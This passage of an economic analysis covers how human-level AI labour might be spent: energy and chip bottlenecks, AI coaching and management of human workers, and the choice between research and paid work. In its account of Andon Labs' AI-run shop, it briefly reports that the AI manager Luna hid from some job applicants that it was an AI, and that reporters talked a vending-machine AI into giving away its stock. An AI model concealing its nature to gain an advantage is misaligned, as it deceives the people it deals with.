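| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 | — |

The first doubling takes about four years under fairly realistic assumptions, and the second takes about two. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year. The IEA expects the world's electricity use to grow by 3.8 per cent in 2027. At that rate, it would take nearly 19 years to double.

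AI could expand faster than the electricity supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Tripling the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would take another 970 terawatt-hours, slightly less than the IEA expects the whole world's use to grow in 2026. The main limit in the first year or two would therefore be the lines and substations that carry power to the data centres, along with other users' willingness to give up electricity, rather than total generation.

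Energy also matters less to long-run growth than one might expect from its slow first doubling. In part 4 of Binder's series, making energy free shortens the economy's fastest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. Even after a sudden success with fusion, growth would still depend on how fast other industries could expand.

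### Objections to the model

Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape parts for other machines, would be scarce at first. Binder agrees, and in his model this shortage is the main reason the first doubling takes years. He expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save only a few months, because much of what the economy owns is housing, and people still use most of the rest. Shulman pointed to American industry's switch to military production in the Second World War as a precedent for converting factories. That switch took several years even though the government treated it as urgent.

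Construction delays cost more when an economy grows quickly, because idle equipment could have been producing more equipment. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) gives a simple formula. If an economy would grow at a rate *a* without delays, and new equipment takes *T* years to start working, its growth rate *g* satisfies:

*g* = *a*e<sup>−*gT*</sup>

With *a* = 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in about 10 months if *T* is zero, 14 months if it is half a year and 22 months if it is two years. Binder answers this objection by arguing that the average delay is shorter than the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its materials for about three months on average. His replies are convincing for factories that can be built in months, but weaker for power lines, because he assumes that AI removes all the time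 spent on regulation.

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This holds only if the freed workers can learn the task quickly, as they could with many jobs on a building site but probably not with repairing the most complex chipmaking machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links like these hold back growth for decades. Binder assumes full automation at the start, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it takes to get there, so both could be right. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but regards that as a question about technology rather than economics.

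Regulation could also slow or forbid construction. Binder replies that a state or country that banned robots would fall behind its neighbours in wealth and military strength, so some government would allow them. He also argues that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a reasonable reply to doubts that the economy will ever grow so fast. However, a company assigning its AI labour this year would care a great deal about a delay of a few years, and might choose software research instead.

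The model also starts later than human-level AI as defined here, because that definition doesn't require an AI to control a body. Binder expects little delay between the two, because an AI that can do every remote job should be able to operate a robot. But someone still has to build the robots before his calculation applies.

### New chip factories

Chip production might be the slowest part of the industrial economy to expand. A reader of Binder's first post objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips in a year would be difficult with present technology. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for their long delays by building more of them in advance. He added that he had not studied the question in detail.

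An input-output table can hide a shortage of this kind because each row combines many products. A million dollars' worth of drills counts the same as a million dollars' worth of parts for ASML's lithography machines, but a chipmaker that lacks an ASML machine can't use drills instead. Shulman noted that many of ASML's suppliers make parts that no one else makes. He expected these parts to become much cheaper if the industry made 10 or 100 times as many chips, but each supplier would first have to expand.

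A chip factory takes years to build, and its early output still contains many faulty chips. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding and correcting the causes of faults one at a time. AI labour could find the causes faster, but it would still have to wait months for each batch of wafers. Binder lists rising yields and the setting of concrete among the physical processes that more thinking cannot make instantaneous.

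AI labour could help existing chip factories sooner. If it raised a factory's yield from 70 to 80 per cent, the factory would produce 14 per cent more working chips with the same machines. These gains would be largest for new manufacturing processes, where yields have the most room to rise. TSMC and its competitors would have to give AI systems access to their production data, which they guard closely.

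### What AI labour could do in its first year

In the first weeks, AI workers could improve the software that runs data centres, cooling systems and grids. They could also prepare permit applications, carry out engineering studies for new power lines and work out how data centres could use less power at peak times. If this work allowed a tenth of the 50 gigawatts of AI data centres under construction to connect a year early, the extra 5 gigawatts would run about 3.3 million chips. A software improvement that doubled the work done by every chip would be worth far more, but the early connections would increase the number of chips that could use it.

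By the end of the year, the fastest builders could have finished some battery, solar panel and robot factories, and installed more solar farms and batteries at sites that already had a grid connection. Most new power lines, chip factories and nuclear plants would still be under construction. Binder finds that energy production could not double within two years even if the economy were fully automated and reinvested everything it could.

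Robots would do little of this work. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, according to Forethought, so even a tenfold increase would bring the total to a million at most. People would have to build the first robot factories and most of the new power plants, perhaps with AI directing them.

The shortage of physical labour and equipment limits how much AI labour the energy sector could use in that year. The first few thousand AI engineers assigned to a delayed project might save months by finding errors and rearranging the work. Once they had prepared every plan that the available crews could carry out, another thousand would add almost nothing until more workers, transformers and turbines arrived.

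## Managing human workers

AI labour could ease the shortage of construction crews by getting more physical work from the existing population. Shulman told Patel that even in a modern factory, workers spend little of their paid time moving their hands and most of it looking at things or deciding what to change. If AI did the looking and deciding, and gave instructions through a smartphone and headset, workers could spend more of the day on physical tasks. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could join them. As an illustration, Shulman supposed that physical motion makes up 10 per cent of today's work, in which case a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold.

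Shulman also saw room for improvement in poor countries. Mean income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn over $100,000. If AI supplied the missing skills, output per worker might rise five- or tenfold. He called this view naive because it ignores the time needed to build new tools for the workers.

Better direction can make existing workers more productive, much as better AI software gets more out of existing chips. A coaching program, for example, could reach anyone with a smartphone as soon as it was ready. Better schooling is more like a new chip design, since it helps only people who have yet to start work. If careers last 40 years, a reformed school system will have taught only a quarter of the workforce ten years after its first pupils take jobs.

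Human workers are less comparable to chips when it comes to carrying out new instructions. A data centre runs whatever software its owner installs, but a person has to agree to follow the instructions, learn the movements and live near the work.

### Executive, coordinator and coach

Managing people involves at least three jobs, which need different information and different amounts of authority.

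| Job | What the AI decides | Information it needs | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Goals, budgets, what to sell and whom to hire | Accounts, prices, customers' demand | Power to sign contracts, spend money and dismiss staff |
| Coordinator | Who does which task, when and with what materials | Stock levels, staff skills and hours, progress on each task | Power to set shifts and order supplies within a budget |
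| Coach | A worker's next action | Live pictures and sound from the workplace | Almost none, if the worker can ignore the advice |

An AI coach could start soonest, because a worker can try it without the employer changing anything. An AI coordinator needs access to the company's records, and an AI executive needs owners who will trust it with their money.

The jobs also differ in how much an hour of AI labour earns. Suppose a worker produces $20 of value an hour and a coach doubles this. If the AI watches one worker continuously, it adds $20 an hour, a fifth of what it could earn at skilled work that pays $100. If each worker needs help for only three minutes an hour, the same AI labour can serve 20 workers and add $400 an hour. Executives and coordinators spread their effort over even more workers. If ten AI managers raised the output of 1,000 such workers by 15 per cent, each manager would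 add $300 an hour.

Coaching a billion workers for just three minutes an hour would take the labour of 50 million people. That is about seven times what OpenAI's chips could supply, according to Epoch AI's central estimate for late 2025. While chips are scarce, their owners would therefore coach crews doing the most valuable work, such as building power lines and chip factories, long before they coached everyone.

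### Forethought's tenfold estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which it describes as a rough research note, Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. It multiplies three gains:

- Individual workers become about 2 times as productive.
- Better planning and organisation make firms about 3 times as productive.
- People who leave office work double the number of manual workers.

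The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

For the first factor, Forethought notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. It then rounds up, because AI might make workers more productive than today's best. The pay range is weak support, because its top is only a third above its midpoint and pay also varies with living costs, danger and the strength of unions.

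Pay gaps between countries are an even worse measure of skill. A bus driver who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much for nearly the same work. Much of the gap Shulman hopes to close therefore comes from roads, machines, reliable electricity and customers' incomes, which a headset cannot supply.

Gaps between workers in the same firm are better evidence, because the workers use similar equipment. But some of the difference comes from strength, dexterity and stamina, which workers cannot gain from advice.

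The second factor is based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average firm. The top firms may also have better machines, stronger brands and more skilled workers. Multiplying their advantage by the gain from better workers therefore probably counts some of that gain twice.

### Trials of AI coaching

AI guidance helps some workers, but most measured productivity gains are well below 100 per cent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a workplace study in which a chatbot that advised customer-support staff during conversations raised their productivity by 15 per cent. Less experienced staff gained up to 30 per cent, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. This supports Forethought's idea that AI can bring average workers closer to the best, though the work involved no physical skill.

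Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested AI guidance for manual work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells and cloning DNA, without protocols or instruction in using the equipment.

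Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. At growing cells, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but a very large one is unlikely.

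The models' lack of knowledge about biology does not fully explain the result. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants had trouble getting accurate answers. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants typed questions and uploaded photographs, whereas the coach Shulman imagines would watch the work and speak up before a mistake. The trial is therefore better evidence about chatbots than about live coaching.

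Ultrasound scanning comes closer to live coaching, because the software tracks the image as the user moves the probe. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then used AI guidance to scan the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8 per cent of cases. The trial did not measure whether the scans led to correct diagnoses or better treatment.

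In a later trial, a novice with AI guidance and an expert each scanned 240 patients. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had done each scan, found no significant difference in what the two sets showed. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* reports that 99.7 per cent of the clips the software recorded automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5 per cent of those novices recorded manually. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the software is designed to record when it detects a good view.

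Results were worse in other studies. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* found that staff in rural and remote communities, with a day of practical training and some online teaching, got diagnostic-quality images in 72 per cent of attempts at one view of the heart and 55 per cent at another. Image quality improved after a user's first ten scans, so people still needed practice even with the software. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, a study of abdominal scans, novices took a median of 85 seconds to find the right view with AI and 53 seconds without it, and their images were no better with AI.

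Heart scanning is unusually well suited to coaching by software. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of this research, points out that the standard views in heart scanning are well defined, so the software has a clear target. Installing a transformer or repairing a pump has more steps and fewer standard views. A human-level AI could understand such work, but the person following its instructions would still need practice.

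### Trials of better management

Experiments with human consultants suggest that better management raises productivity, but by much less than a factor of three. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, higher efficiency and smaller inventories. The plants kept their existing machines and most of their workers, so the experiment isolates the effect of management better than a comparison between top and average firms does. It does not show how much a far better manager could raise productivity.

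AI advice has had more mixed results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, but those who had been doing badly lost about 8 per cent, apparently because they asked about harder problems. In customer support, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most.

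Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has gone further and let AI run businesses. By August 2025 its seven AI-run vending machines had brought in over $14,000 in revenue, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company then moved to businesses with human staff. In 2026 it gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit.

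Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market in San Francisco, designed the shop's brand, chose its stock and hired its staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes how Luna set prices and schedules by itself and took problems such as broken tools to a "Board". Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had made sales but no profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that visitors in September found no customers there.

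Luna was too lenient as a manager. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and spent months giving warnings and extra training to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna also made mistakes in staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

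A second agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. It arranged the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It handled daily operations less well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

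In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. By November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. A business this small has too little for a manager to improve.

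The losses are weak evidence about AI's ability, because many new shops lose money and neither business was compared with one managed by a human. The mistakes are more informative. Andon Labs attributes Mona's strange orders to limited memory, since an order stops influencing the model once it falls outside the text the model can process at one time. A stock database and a list of the kitchen's equipment would prevent some of these errors. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was weaker than Anthropic's best model at the time.

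Larger firms already keep such records, but a coordinator can act only on what they contain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks scrapped an AI stock-counting system after installing it nationwide. Even an excellent coordinator would order the wrong supplies if it received the wrong counts.

### More workers with the same tools

Forethought assumes in its third factor that people leaving office work can double physical output. But a second worker adds little to a building site with only one excavator. Shulman's figure of 10 per cent for physical motion raises a similar problem, because workers spend some of the remaining time waiting for a machine to finish.

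Suppose output is proportional to *K*<sup>0.4</sup>*L*<sup>0.6</sup>, where *K* is equipment and *L* is the number of workers multiplied by how much each can do. Doubling the number of workers then multiplies output by only 1.5 if equipment stays the same. The table shows this calculation for Forethought's factors and for the trials' gains of 15 per cent from coaching and 17 per cent from management.

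| Assumptions | Gain from more and better workers | Gain from better-run firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors, with equipment growing to match | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| Forethought's factors, with today's equipment | 2.3 times | 3 times | 6.9 times |
| Gains from trials, with today's equipment | 1.6 times | 1.17 times | 1.9 times |

All three rows assume that the number of manual workers doubles. The figure in the last row is probably too low for human-level AI, because the trials tested human consultants and an early chatbot. The figure in the second could be too low for factories that now close at night, because a second shift can use the same machines. But a tenfold rise would almost certainly need new equipment, which takes time to build even with plenty of workers. A twofold rise within a few years would be much easier to reach and would still help considerably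 with building power plants and robot factories.

### Trust, law and refusal

Forethought suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them in real time. The recordings would also let an employer measure every pause in their work. Workers may refuse to wear the devices, or agree only if the employer cannot use the recordings for discipline. A firm whose output doubled could pay them to agree, though it might prefer to hire people who are less able to refuse.

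Some people will accept AI as a client. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch in February 2026, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). But registering takes little effort, and the figure does not show how many of them did any work.

Workers find it hard to argue with an AI manager. In interviews described in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), they reported that their workplaces assumed the AI's decisions were correct. They wanted to see how it allocated work, challenge patterns over time, and discuss and fix its instructions. They had also been able to negotiate exceptions with human managers. An AI manager that discourages objections loses information it needs. Mona, for example, learned about the missing stove from the baristas.

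Employees might also exploit an AI boss. In workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers imagined AI copies of themselves extending their authority, while workers worried about recognition and fairness. In one invented story, an employee embezzles from a company with AI bosses and then moves to another one. This fear has some basis, since *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded an earlier AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock.

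AI managers can be dishonest too. Luna did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

Under European Union law, an AI could suggest a worker's next step much more freely than it could dismiss someone. A 2024 directive on platform work (work assigned through apps) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. The EU's AI Act treats AI that hires, evaluates or monitors employees as high-risk, and generally bans systems that infer employees' emotions.

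Liability also keeps people involved. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that a researcher at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer at Mona's café got food poisoning. At the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so Luna's authority comes from the company. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists wage setting, consent to working for an AI, and responsibility for unlawful instructions among the unsettled questions when AI agents hire people. A company directing 100,000 workers through AI would face these questions on a far larger scale and might require people to approve dangerous instructions, which would slow the work.

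Competition could spread AI management even if most existing firms rejected it. The introduction to Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours describes a world in which companies run entirely by AI are faster and cheaper, and gradually drive out those that rely on human decisions. But new firms need time to win customers and acquire equipment, so AI management would spread much more slowly this way than a software update does.

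### Why the gain happens only once

Forethought calls the rise in output from AI directing human workers a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. At the rate Shulman gave for 2023, one doubling every eight months, AI software would match a tenfold rise (3.3 doublings) in a little over two years and could then keep improving. Unlike better management, better software also increases the supply of workers, in this case AI researchers.

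Cheap robots would end most of the gain. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $1.14 an hour, before electricity and repairs. Even a perfectly coached worker would have to accept a similar wage to compete at any task the robot can do as well as a person. Forethought expects people to keep tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage until robots are better at everything. Shulman thinks human hands and legs will lose their economic value once there are nearly as many robots as people.

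Coaching is therefore most valuable in the first years, while robots are scarce and people have to build the factories that will make more of them. It may also shorten that period. Forethought notes that data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, and recordings of coached workers could help developers train robots to do the same jobs.

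## Research or paid work: what companies and governments would choose

An owner of AI chips could leave research to others and sell AI labour for work that people already pay for, such as coaching builders, answering customers' questions and drafting contracts. Shulman expected AI software research to come first because its returns would be higher. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect most AI labour to do ordinary jobs, both before and after AI surpasses people at research.

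### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett start from American productivity growth. Output per hour has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988, and about half of that came from giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Official statistics attribute 0.2 points to private research, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research. Research spending therefore accounts for roughly 20 per cent (0.4 / 1.9) of the growth in output per hour. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques account for much of the rest.

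Employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on researchers, so most of the wages that AI could replace are outside research. Inventors get little of the benefit of their research, most of which goes to other firms and to customers, so a company that owns AI labour has less reason to use it for research than society as a whole does.

Erdil and Barnett's last argument is that by the time AI can do everything a research job requires, it will already have taken over many routine jobs. The O*NET catalogue of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that reasoning alone was enough for six of them. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Other research jobs also need physical work, long projects and coordination with colleagues.

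This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research, which has no toxic materials or tissue samples. The argument also concerns full automation, but a company can gain a lot from AI that does only part of the research. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, but did none of it fully autonomously. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI research, unlike other research, could speed itself up, but they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop the acceleration early.

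### The most valuable use and the first use

Erdil and Barnett compare the total contribution of research with that of all other labour. They estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, and that research has about a fifth of this effect, or 0.12 per cent. An owner, however, has to decide where to put the next AI worker, and for that decision the same figures favour research, at least from society's point of view.

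If AI added labour equal to 1 per cent of the human workforce, using it in ordinary jobs would raise output by 0.6 per cent. Research employs only about a twentieth as much labour, so the same AI workers would add about 20 per cent to the research workforce. If laboratories and equipment grew to match, output would eventually be about 2.2 per cent higher. The extra equipment would cost money and the gain might take years, but research can employ fewer workers in total and still be the better use of an additional one. How much of the gain a firm can keep therefore matters more than the 20 per cent increase, since firms hire few researchers partly because so much of the gain goes to others.

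A small share of AI labour could also be enough to transform research. If owners divided AI labour in proportion to present wages, research of all kinds would get 1/21 of it, or about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI's chips in late 2025 could supply about 7 million workers, so about 330,000 of them would be researchers. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. AI research could therefore speed up before the rest of the economy does, as Shulman expects, even if about 95 per cent of AI labour does ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

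Most copies will probably do something other than AI research, partly because there will be so many of them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, using leading models. If five companies each used a million agents for AI research, that would be 15 per cent of the total at the low end and 3 per cent at the high end.

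### Why past averages may not hold

The growth figures come from a period in which research effort grew slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year, and that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year if recent trends continued, because computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it does ten times as much work as it did a year earlier. Data from the slow period may be a poor guide to research on that scale.

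AI labour would become abundant for ordinary jobs as quickly as for research, so abundance would favour research only if the returns to research fell more slowly than the returns to other work. AI software research has one advantage, because it produces more AI labour.

Suppose a company spends a tenth of its AI labour for a year on software research and doubles the efficiency of its models. The research costs it a tenth of a year's sales. It then has twice as much labour to sell, and if the price stays the same, it recovers the cost in about five weeks. If the extra supply pushes the price down by 40 per cent, sales rise by only 20 per cent and recovery takes six months. Software research is a good investment in both cases, but in the second, a rival that catches up within six months could eliminate the profit.

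A developer also captures more of the gain from a discovery than most inventors do, because it can use the discovery on its own chips without selling it to anyone. Computing cost Anthropic 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That is about $9.7 billion out of $16.8 billion. An improvement that let the company do the same work with a fifth fewer chips would be worth nearly $2 billion a quarter.

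Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown made a similar point to investors in November, in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. Brown called such discoveries "compute multipliers" and said each new one adds to the effect of earlier ones, which makes the advantage hard for rivals to copy.

Customers still get part of the gain because developers compete. In the same month, Anthropic priced its new Fable 5.2 model 20 per cent below the model it replaced. Rivals also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic told investors that distillation had accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue before it curbed the practice in the third quarter. A developer's advantage from one discovery may therefore last months rather than years.

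### Tasks left to people

Jones and Tonetti provide evidence for both sides. In a draft from January 2026, they calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have missed nearly all of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation. But automation is worthwhile in Jones and Tonetti's model because machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people do, and those improvements come from new ideas, so research and broad automation depended on each other.

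Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth than Shulman does. In their draft, continued automation makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Output over the next 75 years follows much the same path whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few for ever, because the tasks still done by people limit total output in both cases. Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers will change. The numbers are also based on past automation, so they would not apply if AI learned the remaining tasks within a few years.

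Tasks left to people also limit what an owner can earn from ordinary work. A law firm will pay for AI to draft contracts until its partners have no time to review more. After that, extra drafts are worth little, just as extra AI researchers are worth little to a laboratory that lacks chips for experiments.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, treats the choice as an investment problem. In the model, computing power can go to training, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, or to running AI on tasks it has already learned. Output can go to consumption, ordinary equipment, chips, or research on chips and software. Because the return on training includes all the work that AI later takes over, the best plan in the model is to invest far more in AI than the world does now.

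GATE's results therefore match Erdil and Barnett's view that the value comes from broad automation, and Shulman's view that it is worth giving up a lot now to get better AI sooner. But GATE's planner acts for the whole economy, so the model does not show what a single company would do. The model also measures research by spending, so it is a poor guide to how many AI workers should become researchers.

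### How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies' spending is a more direct test. Epoch AI compared spending on computing for research, including training, with spending on computing for customers at three companies in 2025. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-exchange documents, and those for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share of the two |
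|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two smaller companies had few customers to serve, so their high shares may reflect weak demand more than a preference for research. Anthropic is a better test because its sales have grown quickly. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the computing went to research and development and less than a third to customers.

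The share of computing used for customers thus fell from about 40 per cent in 2025 to less than a third, while revenue in six months was more than three times that of the whole previous year. Differences in accounting may explain some of the fall. Anthropic used most of its chips for purposes other than serving customers, even though each dollar of computing for customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue on average.

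Anthropic could apparently have sold more by doing less research, because it seems to have had enough demand. In a November survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience (2026), 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had reported in April that even record spending on data centres was not enough to meet demand. The survey is imperfect evidence that Anthropic could have sold more, because it also counts limits that are part of a customer's subscription. Extra sales would probably also have earned less than the average sale.

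Only some research computing is AI labour, however, because most research chips train and test models rather than run AI systems that do the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took two-thirds of all the company's computing, AI-driven research used about 8 per cent of the total, compared with perhaps 30 per cent for customers.

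On this rough estimate, customers get three to four times as much AI labour as Anthropic's own research does. The ratio is higher if the 12 per cent includes experiments that AI started. Shulman's preferred use therefore gets most of the chips, while Erdil and Barnett's gets most of the AI labour. The balance could shift as AI becomes better at research. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, covers how AI companies might move computing from inference to training as self-improving AI approaches.

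Epoch AI estimates that probably more than half of the world's AI compute serves users other than the five leading developers. These users have no AI research programmes on the scale of the leading developers' programmes.

### What customers use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude. In the edition covering spring 2026, about 35 per cent of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). About a sixth produced code or other technical work. These figures leave out Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so they understate how much Claude is used for programming.

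Computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 per cent of Claude's use but 4 per cent of American employment. Transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented. AI labour has therefore spread less evenly than Erdil and Barnett predicted when they described automation across a very wide range of industries. It has gone first to programming, which is both ordinary paid work and a large part of AI research. A company that trains a model to write better software for its customers also makes the model more useful for its own research, so it has had little need so far to choose between research and paid work.

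The Index also tests the idea that AI labour goes to high-paid work first. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors $37, but a conversation about a marketing manager's task uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as one about an editor's. High-paid work may therefore earn little more per chip than low-paid work. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

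In much of this use, AI helps a person rather than replacing them. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of messages in a chat, but only one instruction in Claude Code. Some of the computing that customers buy therefore supplies less labour than it would if it ran a team of autonomous agents.

### How customers pay for research

AI companies pay for research with money from customers or investors. In 2025, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion of revenue left after paying for the computing that served its customers. Its research computing cost $4.1 billion, so investors covered more than half of that and most staff costs. In the first half of 2026, the company had over $13 billion left, more than twice the cost of its research computing.

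Selling AI labour can therefore increase research, even though it takes chips away from research at first. Willison relays a report that Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing, including computing for research as well as for customers. Such a company can use this year's revenue to buy next year's research chips. Companies also learn where their models fail from customers, and can train on some of those customers' conversations.

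This partly resolves the disagreement between Shulman and his critics. A company that wants to reach better AI as fast as possible may still put most of its AI labour into paid work for a year or two, if it can spend the revenue on more chips. If no more chips are available at any price, the extra revenue is worth much less, and the company has more reason to use its existing chips for research.

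AI companies can spend more than they earn for a time if investors cover the difference. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI then committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest companies plan data centres that would cost far more than their present profits, but concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop them soon.

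### How the choice depends on the chooser

A company in a close race loses more by falling behind in research than by losing some sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's plan for investors as depending on AI that improves AI, with a warning that its business will lose to rivals without such AI. A company in this position would give research more chips than this year's revenue justifies, especially software research, which produces results soonest.

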